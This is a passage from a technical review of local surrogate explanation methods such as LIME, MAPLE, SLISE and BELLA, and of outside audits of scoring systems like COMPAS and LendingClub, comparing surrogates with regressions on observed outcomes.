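Plumb and colleagues also fitted MAPLE to outcomes and used the metric to test how well it explained its own predictions. MAPLE fits a new line for every case, so the line at one case may not match its predictions nearby. The line and the predictions differed by 0.047 on Crimes but by 0.181 on Music, where LIME's explanation of MAPLE did little worse (0.189). The coefficient in a direct local regression's fit at a case can therefore differ from the rate at which its predictions change as the case's features change.

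### Why LIME wins in larger neighbourhoods

When Plumb and colleagues increased the noise from 0.1 to 0.25, MAPLE remained significantly more faithful on Autompgs, Happiness, Housing and red wine, which have 8 to 12 features. LIME was significantly more faithful on Communities, Crimes and Music, which have 70 or more. Plumb and colleagues consider 0.25 unreasonably large for a local explanation in high dimensions, because changes in many features add up. The typical distance from the case rises from 0.28 to 0.71 with eight features and from 1.0 to 2.5 with 103.

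Distance alone does not explain why the ranking changes, since both methods face the same test. Suppose the black box is linear near the case. An explanation can then have the wrong level, the wrong slopes or both, and its mean squared error is

(error in level)² + (noise scale × length of the slope error)²

Only the second part grows with the noise scale. For example, suppose explanation A has a level error of 0.3 and a slope error of length 0.5, while explanation B has a level error of 0.2 and a slope error of length 2. At a noise scale of 0.1, their total errors are 0.30 and 0.28, so B is slightly better. At 0.25, they are 0.33 and 0.54, so A is much better.

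MAPLE probably resembles the second explanation when there are many features. It learns from observed rows, in which correlated features rarely change separately, so their individual slopes are poorly determined. The test, however, changes every feature separately. LIME's synthetic points also vary each feature separately and are widely spread, so a noisier test more closely matches the data to which LIME fits its line. But Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) found in *s-LIME* that LIME's surrogate may degenerate as the bandwidth approaches zero.

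The formula also shows that the test at 0.1 is a weak test of slopes. A linear function that reproduces a standardised outcome exactly from uncorrelated features has a slope vector of length 1. A flat explanation with the correct level would score 0.1 on such a function, lower than any error that LIME or MAPLE had on the SVR. The test at 0.25 gives slopes more weight, but because it moves 103 features independently, many of its points describe communities that could not exist. LIME's advantage at 0.25 matters to someone studying the black box, but a regulator can learn little from it about real communities.

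### SLISE fits black-box outputs at observed rows

Other methods use existing rows instead of synthetic points. *Explaining any black box model using real data* (Björklund, Henelius and colleagues, 2023) uses SLISE, which fits a linear model to the black box's predictions for these rows. The linear model must pass exactly through the prediction being explained. Under this constraint, SLISE looks for a model that comes within a tolerance ε of the black box at as many rows as possible, and it ignores the rest. A penalty on the coefficients keeps the explanation simple.

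SLISE chooses an applicant's neighbours by whether the same line describes their predictions, not by distance, so it can include a very different applicant and leave out a nearly identical one. In the experiments, the researchers chose ε so that the explanation would cover about half the rows. The slope therefore describes a large group of cases whose predictions fit one line, not necessarily the region around the applicant.

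Using real rows keeps the explanation from relying on inputs unlike those the black box learned from. In one example, a neural network classifies jets, sprays of particles from simulated proton collisions, by whether a quark or a gluon produced them. Randomly perturbed jets could violate the conservation of energy. For one jet that the network rated 84% likely to come from a quark, SLISE assigned positive contributions to the jet's narrow shape and high momentum. This agrees with physical theory, in which gluon jets are generally wider. Theory provides a check that most real datasets lack, although here it only confirms the signs of a few coefficients for one jet.

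Björklund and colleagues also measured how far an explanation's prediction for the nearest other case was from the black box's. On the jets, the average difference was 0.037 for SLISE, 0.070 for a single linear model of the whole dataset, and 0.158 for LIME without bins. The global model came within 0.1 of the black box on 74% of the jets, the same share as a typical SLISE explanation.

SLISE performed worse when rows were scarce. On a dataset of just 32 cars, its average error was 0.137, compared with 0.157 for the global model, a small difference given how much the errors varied. Repeated runs also ranked the features less consistently, with correlations between rankings of 0.999 on the jets, 0.816 on the cars and 0.664 on images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels each. The researchers attribute the lower correlations to having few rows relative to the number of features.

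SLISE can also run on observed outcomes, but requiring its line to pass through the case being explained then becomes a problem. If a borrower with a true risk of 17% happened to default, the line would have to pass through 1 instead of 0.17. A new applicant has no outcome yet, so the line would have no point to pass through.

*SLISEMAP* (Björklund, Mäkelä and Puolamäki, 2022) explains all cases at once by placing them on a two-dimensional map where nearby cases have similar linear models. It can be fitted to either outcomes or predictions, but it also needs a new case's outcome or prediction to place that case on the map. On all four datasets compared, LIME without bins matched the black box at the explained case less closely than a single global linear model did. SLISEMAP matched it much more closely, but its local models overfitted when it had too few rows, and most datasets needed a couple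 of hundred.

Seppäläinen, Björklund and colleagues (2023), in *Using Slisemap to interpret physical data*, warn that the same can happen in sparse parts of the map. They recommend shuffling the responses and fitting again. If the fit to the real responses is no better than the fit to the shuffled ones, the method has found no relationship. An analyst can run this check on outcomes without knowing m, but it does not show whether a slope is correct.

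### BELLA's very large neighbourhoods

*BELLA* (Radulovic, Bifet and Suchanek, 2023) sorts the rows by distance from the case and fits a sparse linear model to the nearest ones, starting with at least twice as many rows as features. It repeats the fit with more and more rows and keeps the neighbourhood with the highest lower confidence limit for accuracy. A larger neighbourhood narrows the confidence interval, so this rule favours a wide region if the fit stays good. BELLA never queries the black box, so it can explain observed house prices in the same way as predicted ones.

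Radulovic and colleagues tested BELLA on the predictions of a neural network for 12 datasets. The chosen neighbourhood contained half the training rows on average, and never less than 30%. For Wind, a dataset with 14 features, the neighbourhood contained all the training rows, so BELLA was running a global regression. Its explanations for similar Wind cases were almost identical, with a robustness score of 0.99 out of 1, but a global regression gets a high score automatically.

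BELLA's predictions were closer to the network's than LIME's were on nearly every dataset, and MAPLE's were closer still. On a common scale, the errors averaged 0.02 for MAPLE, 0.05 for BELLA and 0.10 for LIME across the datasets. However, these errors measure the match only at the explained case, where even a flat line can match the network's prediction. SHAP had zero error on every dataset because its contributions add up to the prediction by construction.

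Two rows per feature may be enough to describe the noise-free outputs of a nearly linear model, but in the loan example even 30 neighbours were far too few. BELLA would probably select a larger neighbourhood, because noise lowers its confidence limit most when there are few rows. Its regression would then be closer to a global one than to a local one.

Radulovic and colleagues also tested BELLA on an ordinary linear regression, where the most important features are known. The same five features are the most important for every case in such a model, and BELLA's explanations included 85% of them on average. This tests whether BELLA finds the model's most important features, but not whether their slopes are accurate or whether the model is correct.

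Wide neighbourhoods may lose less accuracy than one would expect. In *ExplainReduce*, Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) generated 500 local explanations for a dataset and selected a few to replace them all. On several datasets, five linear models matched the black box on unseen cases about as well as the full set. On Adult, a dataset of census incomes, one global linear model matched it better than the full sets of local explanations did, perhaps partly because each unseen case was given the explanation of the nearest training case. The study measured agreement with the black box, not with m. If a few linear models are also enough to describe m, a direct regression could pool many more outcomes to estimate each slope.

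### What fidelity scores leave out

*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) compared linear surrogates of whole neural networks, rather than local surrogates, with real outcomes. For medical insurance costs, the surrogate reproduced the network's predictions with an R² of 0.92 but predicted actual costs with an R² of only 0.67. A linear model trained directly on the costs reached 0.78, and the network reached 0.87.

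This gap is suspiciously large. If both linear models were least-squares fits to the same rows, they would differ by the linear trend in the network's errors. That trend would have to account for 0.11 of the 0.13 of variance that the network leaves unexplained, and correcting it would raise the network's R² to 0.98. Part of the gap therefore probably comes from how the surrogate was trained or tested.

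Eshbaugh's second example is more convincing. It uses a network trained on California house prices from districts in the middle 80% of incomes. The network's linear surrogate had a fidelity of about 0.65 both in those districts and in the richest tenth. In the middle group, the surrogate's error on actual prices was 0.2 higher than the network's, but in the richest tenth it was 0.09 lower. The fidelity score therefore gave no indication of which of the two to trust.

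Recent benchmarks of new surrogate methods still score them by how well they agree with the black box. *ABLE* (2025) scores each competing method in that method's own neighbourhood, so a high score may mean only that the neighbourhood was easy to fit. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) measures agreement on 50,000 synthetic points within a fixed radius. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) also tests whether similar real cases receive similar explanations. A linear surrogate of the earlier black box, whose slope has the wrong sign, would get a perfect score on all of these measures.

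### A newer direct method

Craig and Tibshirani (2025), in *Supervised learning pays attention*, tested a relative of MAPLE on observed outcomes. For each case, their method fits a Lasso regression with weights from a random forest. It then blends the result with a Lasso fitted to all the data, using cross-validation to set the proportions. This global model keeps the prediction stable when close neighbours are scarce.

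In a comparison with black-box models on 12 UCI datasets, using 50 random splits of each, the local method had the lowest error on four datasets, tree-based black boxes on seven, and the ordinary Lasso on one. On a crime dataset with 127 features, the local method had 3.1% lower squared error than the Lasso and a random forest had 1.1% lower, while two boosted-tree models did worse than the Lasso. On airfoil noise, which has only five features, the local method's error was 75% lower than the Lasso's, but boosting's was 84% lower.

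This is the opposite of what one would expect if only the number of features mattered. The small differences on the crime data suggest that a global linear model already captures most of what the features can predict, so the local method loses little by relying on it. The relationship in the airfoil data is strongly curved, and boosted trees can fit it with 750 training rows and few features.

Blending has a drawback for someone interested in slopes, because it pulls the local slope toward the global one. If the global slope is 0.2, the local slope is 0.6 and the local model has a weight of 25%, the blended slope is 0.3. Cross-validation chooses that weight because it predicts outcomes well, and the benchmark cannot show whether 0.3 or 0.6 is closer to the true slope at the case.

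## Audits of deployed scoring systems with limited access

These benchmarks used a black box, its training data and the observed outcomes. Outsiders who audit a deployed scoring system usually lack at least one of these. A journalist may have the scores that a court used but no way to compute new ones. A rejected credit applicant may be able to resubmit an online form with different answers, but has no records of who defaulted.

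### Four kinds of access

| Access | Local fit it permits | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | A surrogate at synthetic points | Whether the model's slopes match real outcomes |
| Stored scores, no queries | A surrogate at the recorded cases | Real outcomes, and the effect of any input missing from the file |
| Outcomes, no model | A direct local regression | How the model scores anyone |
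| Stored scores and outcomes | Both fits on the same records, and their difference | The effect of any input missing from the file |

An auditor who can query the system supplies every input, so they can change one and hold the others fixed, which stored scores do not allow. If a score depends partly on a question about employment that the file leaves out, a surrogate fitted to the stored scores attributes part of the effect of employment to features correlated with it, such as age, and adding more records does not correct the mistake. But stored scores contain no noise, so an auditor who has all the features the score depends on needs far fewer scores to fit a surrogate than outcomes to fit a regression.

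To run LIME, an auditor needs query access to the model and either the training inputs or, with binning on, summary statistics of them. An auditor without the training data may have to guess these statistics or take them from another population.

Assuming the wrong range for a feature can reverse the sign of its coefficient. Suppose a model's predicted risk rises by 0.4 per unit of debt ratio, and an applicant's ratio is 0.3. If the auditor assumes that ratios range evenly from 0 to 0.5, the applicant falls into the third of LIME's four bins, and the coefficient is +3.3 percentage points. If the auditor uses statistics from a population whose ratios range evenly from 0 to 0.8, the applicant falls into the second bin, and the coefficient is −5.3 points.

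With binning off, wrong ranges matter only if the model is curved. They change the size of the neighbourhood because the software measures distance in standard deviations, so assuming a standard deviation twice the real one makes the window twice as wide. In the earlier ripple example, widening the window from 0.1 to 0.2 changed the slope from 0.01 to 0.35. An auditor who has to guess the ranges should repeat the analysis with several plausible ones. A model can also behave differently on synthetic inputs than on real ones.

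### One model for the scores, another for the outcomes

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Distill-and-Compare*, designed an audit for someone who has both scores and outcomes for the same people but cannot query the model:

1. The auditor fits a transparent model to the scores by minimising the squared error. This is the mimic model.
2. On the same records and features, the auditor fits a second model of the same class to the observed outcomes. This is the outcome model.
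3. For each feature, the auditor subtracts its contribution in the outcome model from its contribution in the mimic model. A positive difference means that the score assigns more risk to that feature value than the outcomes warrant.
4. The auditor computes a confidence interval for the difference.

Both models are additive, meaning each is a sum of curves, one per feature, with optional terms for pairs of features. Ensembles of short decision trees determine each curve's shape. An auditor can subtract one curve from another but has no obvious way to subtract one random forest from another.

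The scores and outcomes also have to be on a common scale. The Chicago police, for example, used a score from 0 to 500 that was barely related to the outcome rate below 350 but rose steeply with it above 350. Tan and colleagues therefore transformed the score to make it linear in the log-odds of the outcome. After this step, an auditor can no longer tell from the comparison whether a score overstates everyone's risk, because the transformation removes that error.

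They refitted both models on many random subsets of the data to compute the confidence intervals. The variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. Each interval applies to a single value of a feature, so an auditor who checks 50 ages one by one should expect two or three false alarms even if the true curves are identical, or somewhat fewer because the intervals are conservative.

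### From global curves to local slopes

Both models are global, each with one set of curves for the whole population, so neither describes the neighbourhood of a particular person. The same reasoning applies to local fits, because it requires only that the two models use the same records, features and form. Any misfit they share then cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

With local least squares, the difference between the two slopes is exactly the slope of a local fit to y − f(x). An auditor can therefore convert the scores to probabilities, subtract them from the outcomes and regress the result on the features near the case. The standard error from this regression applies to the difference between the two slopes.

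In the earlier example of a black box whose slope has the wrong sign, the regression should give a difference of 0.6. If the standard deviation is 0.1 for the neighbours' debt ratios and 0.38 for the noise, the standard error is 0.12 with 1,000 neighbours and 0.38 with 100. The auditor would detect the fault with 1,000 neighbours but probably not with 100. This comparison needs as many neighbours as direct regression does because the outcomes are noisy.

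A mimic model fitted to the scores and an outcome model of the same class can still differ in how much they smooth. Outcomes are noisier than scores, so cross-validation may lead to a stronger penalty for the outcome model. Suppose a feature's true slope is 0.4 and the score reflects it accurately. If the mimic model recovers 0.4 but the penalty shrinks the outcome model's estimate to 0.2, the auditor will wrongly conclude that the score exaggerates the feature's effect.

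### Two scores with known inputs

Tan and colleagues first tested the method on scores whose inputs they knew. One was a formula that scores how likely a person stopped by New York police is to have a weapon. It gives three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and one for a bulge in the clothing. They used 126,457 stops from 2012, each with 40 features. The mimic model recovered the coefficients 3, 1 and 1, and gave the other features zero. The test was easy because the score is an exact linear function of recorded features, and ordinary linear regression reproduced it just as well.

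The Chicago score, a harder test, estimates the risk that someone will be involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. The police released 16 features and said the score used eight of them. Tan and colleagues gave the mimic model all 16, and it assigned importance to the eight used features and none to the other eight, which included race and sex. The outcome model did assign importance to the unused features, so they contained information that the score could have used.

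In both tests, the file seems to have included every important input to the score, so the results are weaker evidence that the method works when some inputs are missing.

### COMPAS and Lending Club

COMPAS is a commercial score with a secret formula that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and matched them to criminal records. Tan and colleagues had fewer than 7,000 of these cases with both a score and an outcome.

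The mimic and outcome models agreed on the number of prior offences over most of its range, and on ages from 20 to 70. They disagreed elsewhere:

- The score assigned low risk to defendants aged 18 and 19, while the outcomes suggested that their risk was the highest.
- It assigned more risk to African Americans, and less to white defendants, than the outcomes warranted.
- It assigned too much risk to women and too little to men.
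- Above the age of 70, the two confidence intervals did not overlap.

Tan and colleagues note that the outcomes may themselves reflect historical discrimination against African Americans. In that case, a direct regression on the outcomes would reproduce the bias, and the comparison could understate the score's error.

The data are very sparse in some of these regions. Only 0.5% of the people, at most 35, were over 70. If a fifth of them reoffended, the 95% interval for that rate would be about ±13 percentage points. A local slope would be even less certain. If their ages were spread evenly over 13 years, the interval for the change in risk per decade of age would be about ±35 points. The mimic model had much narrower intervals in this region. Tan and colleagues suggest that the developers may have deliberately kept the score simple at extreme ages.

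They also propose an explanation for the youngest defendants. When they allowed pairs of features to interact, very young age interacted strongly with gender, charge degree and length of stay. If COMPAS does not model such interactions well, it may have to assign low risk to all very young defendants because it cannot pick out the ones whose risk is low. The comparison cannot test this explanation, since it shows only that the score and the outcomes differ.

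Tan and colleagues audited the lender LendingClub using loans from 2007 to 2011 that had already matured. In the outcome model, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans issued in 2007 and 2008, around the subprime crisis, than for later ones. This pattern was much weaker in the mimic model. Tan and colleagues suggest that LendingClub was slow to update its model. But the outcome model was also fitted to the loans' eventual outcomes, which nobody knew when the loans were scored.

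### Testing for missing features

The mimic model reproduced COMPAS poorly, with a typical error of 2.0 points. If all ten scores were equally common, this would leave about half of the variance in scores unexplained. A linear model and a random forest did no better, so a more flexible mimic model would probably not have helped. Adding 3,000 people who had scores but no outcomes also helped little, reducing the error to 1.98, and training on 1,000 people raised it only to 2.1.

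Tan and colleagues suspected that the file lacked important inputs, so they devised a test that measures the correlation between the mimic model's errors and the outcome model's errors. If a missing feature affects both the score and the outcome, the two models should make their largest errors on the same people. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS. For the other three scores, the intervals included zero or came very close to it.

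A correlation of 0.1 between the signed errors of the mimic model and the outcome model can still indicate that an important feature is missing, because noise in the outcomes keeps the correlation low. Suppose one missing feature causes all of the mimic model's error and also shifts the true risk by a standard deviation of five percentage points (0.05). If the outcome model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation is only 0.1.

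The test cannot detect a feature that the score uses but that is unrelated to the outcome. An auditor might especially want to find such a feature, because it changes scores without making them more accurate.

A missing feature can also distort the comparison between the two models. Suppose unemployment adds 30 percentage points to the predicted risk but only 10 points to the true risk, and each decade of age lowers the chance of unemployment by 10 points. If the data omit employment, the mimic model overstates the decline in risk with age by three points per decade, and the outcome model overstates it by one. The auditor would conclude that the score's age effect is too strong by two points per decade, even if it is correct. The distortions cancel only if the score and the outcome depend equally on the missing feature.

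### The dispute over COMPAS

ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. According to ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score after adjustment for age, gender, criminal history and later reoffending. Northpointe, which sells COMPAS, called ProPublica's regressions misspecified. ProPublica replied that they were meant only to test whether race was related to the score after these adjustments, not to predict reoffending.

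Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) argued in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* that ProPublica had adjusted for age incorrectly by sorting defendants into three broad age groups and treating everyone in a group as the same age. The scores fall continuously with age, and fastest among the young. In the Broward data, the median age was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants.

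Suppose Black defendants in one age group average 27 years old and white defendants 33. Rudin and colleagues' estimate of the age effect implies that the Black defendants would score 0.34 points higher from age alone on the raw scale behind the 1–10 score. A regression that treats the two groups as equally old would attribute this gap to race. The actual average ages are probably closer together, so the error would be smaller.

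Rudin and colleagues estimated the age effect from the lower edge of a plot of score against age. According to Northpointe's documentation, every input except the defendant's current age and age at first arrest can only raise the score. The lowest score at each age should therefore belong to someone with no other risk factors, so the lower edge shows the contribution of age. They found that this edge bends, although the documentation describes a straight line. For the general score, it falls by 0.056 points per year up to age 33 and by 0.021 points per year after 50.

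This method works only because scores contain no noise. It would not work on observed outcomes of 0 and 1, which have no such edge. Unmeasured features do not distort the result if, for most ages, the data include someone with the lowest possible risk on all of those features. Rudin and colleagues could not fully check this condition because they had none of the questionnaire items on work and education or on substance abuse.

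They then subtracted the age effect and predicted the rest of the general score from criminal history. Adding race to a linear model reduced the typical error only from 0.573 to 0.562. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known.

That conclusion is stronger than the numbers support, because a feature can have a substantial slope and still barely change the prediction error. If the two racial groups are equally large and race is uncorrelated with the other features, this reduction in error corresponds to an average gap of about 0.22 points between the groups, which is as large as the effect of four years of age among younger defendants. The gap could come from questionnaire answers missing from the file, so it does not show that the formula uses race. But the small change in error is not a good reason to dismiss a gap of this size.

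Rudin and colleagues also criticised two other studies of the same scores. They thought Tan and colleagues had probably chosen the right form of model, but argued that the missing questionnaire answers made the results invalid, because a mimic model would substitute age for any missing answer correlated with it.

The two studies appear to disagree about the youngest defendants. Tan and colleagues' mimic model assigned low risk at 18 and 19, while Rudin and colleagues' age effect is highest at those ages. Both could be right if very young defendants tend to give lower-risk answers to the questions missing from the data. Their scores would then be low given their recorded features, even though youth itself raises the score.

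The other study, Stevenson and Slobogin's *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth* (2018), found that age alone accounted for 57% of the variation in COMPAS's separate score for violent reoffending, compared with about 20% for criminal history. Rudin and colleagues' objection that the study used only linear models does not undermine the age result, because the regression had a separate term for each year of age and could follow any curve. The objection about missing features does apply. Stevenson and Slobogin acknowledge that age may be standing in for employment status, but argue that this makes little functional difference because young people get higher scores either way.

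That answer is enough to show who gets high scores, but not whether finding a job would lower a defendant's score. The disagreement is partly over whether an explanation should be true to the model or to the data.

Rudin and colleagues quote Northpointe's response to them in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020). The company said its guide for practitioners was an informal description and that variable transformations were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues took this as a sign that COMPAS may indeed transform age nonlinearly, and pointed out that the guide's "informal" description is an equation.

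Northpointe also said that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. When Rudin and colleagues switched to arrests, they found a somewhat clearer relationship between the score and criminal history, which weakens their earlier finding that the score hardly depends on criminal history.

The number of inputs was also disputed. Rudin and colleagues had described COMPAS as based on up to 137 variables. The company, by then renamed equivant, had already objected to that figure in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, because most of the 137 describe a defendant's needs and do not enter the risk score. Rudin and colleagues agreed that the violent score uses at most 26. They had data for 11 of these, so more than half of the inputs were missing even by the smaller count.

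Alexandra Chouldechova argued in *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment* that publishing a simple formula would not be enough. Judges use scores to inform their decisions about defendants, but the risk of reoffending is only one consideration. Even a perfect estimate would therefore not settle how a judge should use it.

### Explanations from stored predictions alone

Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *ExplainerPFN*, propose a method for auditors who have stored predictions but neither outcomes nor queries. ExplainerPFN is a neural network that takes a table of features and predictions and estimates the Shapley values for each row. They trained it entirely on synthetic data:

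1. A program generates a random network of causes and effects and uses it to create a table with a yes-or-no target.
2. A small neural network learns to predict the target.
3. A standard algorithm computes Shapley values for that network's predictions, with full access to it.
4. ExplainerPFN learns to estimate these values from the features and predictions alone.

A final adjustment makes each row's values add up to the difference between its prediction and the average.

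Predictions at real cases do not determine a unique explanation. The earlier model with two identical debt ratios had slopes of 2.4 and −2, but it made the same predictions as a model with slopes of 0.2 and 0.2. ExplainerPFN can only return an average of the explanations that were plausible in its training examples. Fonseca and Stoyanovich call this being true to the data, but the data here are features and predictions, without outcomes, so the method cannot reveal that the black box's predictions are wrong.

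They tested it on 11 real datasets by comparing its estimates with exact Shapley values. For a random forest, the correlation ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, with a median of 0.44. For a neural network, the median was 0.46. How well the estimates match the exact values depends heavily on the dataset, and an auditor without access to the model cannot tell how well they match on the dataset being audited.

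For comparison, Fonseca and Stoyanovich trained other models on a few exact explanations of each black box. ExplainerPFN did better than the strongest type of comparison model on 10 of the 11 random-forest datasets when that model was trained on two explanations, but on only four when it was trained on ten. No comparison model trained on two explanations had a correlation above 0.42 on any dataset, so the results do not support their statement that two can be enough for high fidelity.

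In a case study of public health insurance in Alabama that used only four features, the correlation was 0.32. ExplainerPFN usually got the direction of each feature's effect right but overestimated the contribution of age. Fonseca and Stoyanovich acknowledge that it systematically misjudges the size of effects and gets worse as the number of features grows. They recommend it for deciding which systems to investigate further, but prefer methods with access to the model when possible.

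They did not compare it with a local regression on the same stored predictions, which needs no pretraining. Since the predictions contain no noise, such a regression could work well if the file includes the model's inputs and those inputs are not too strongly correlated.
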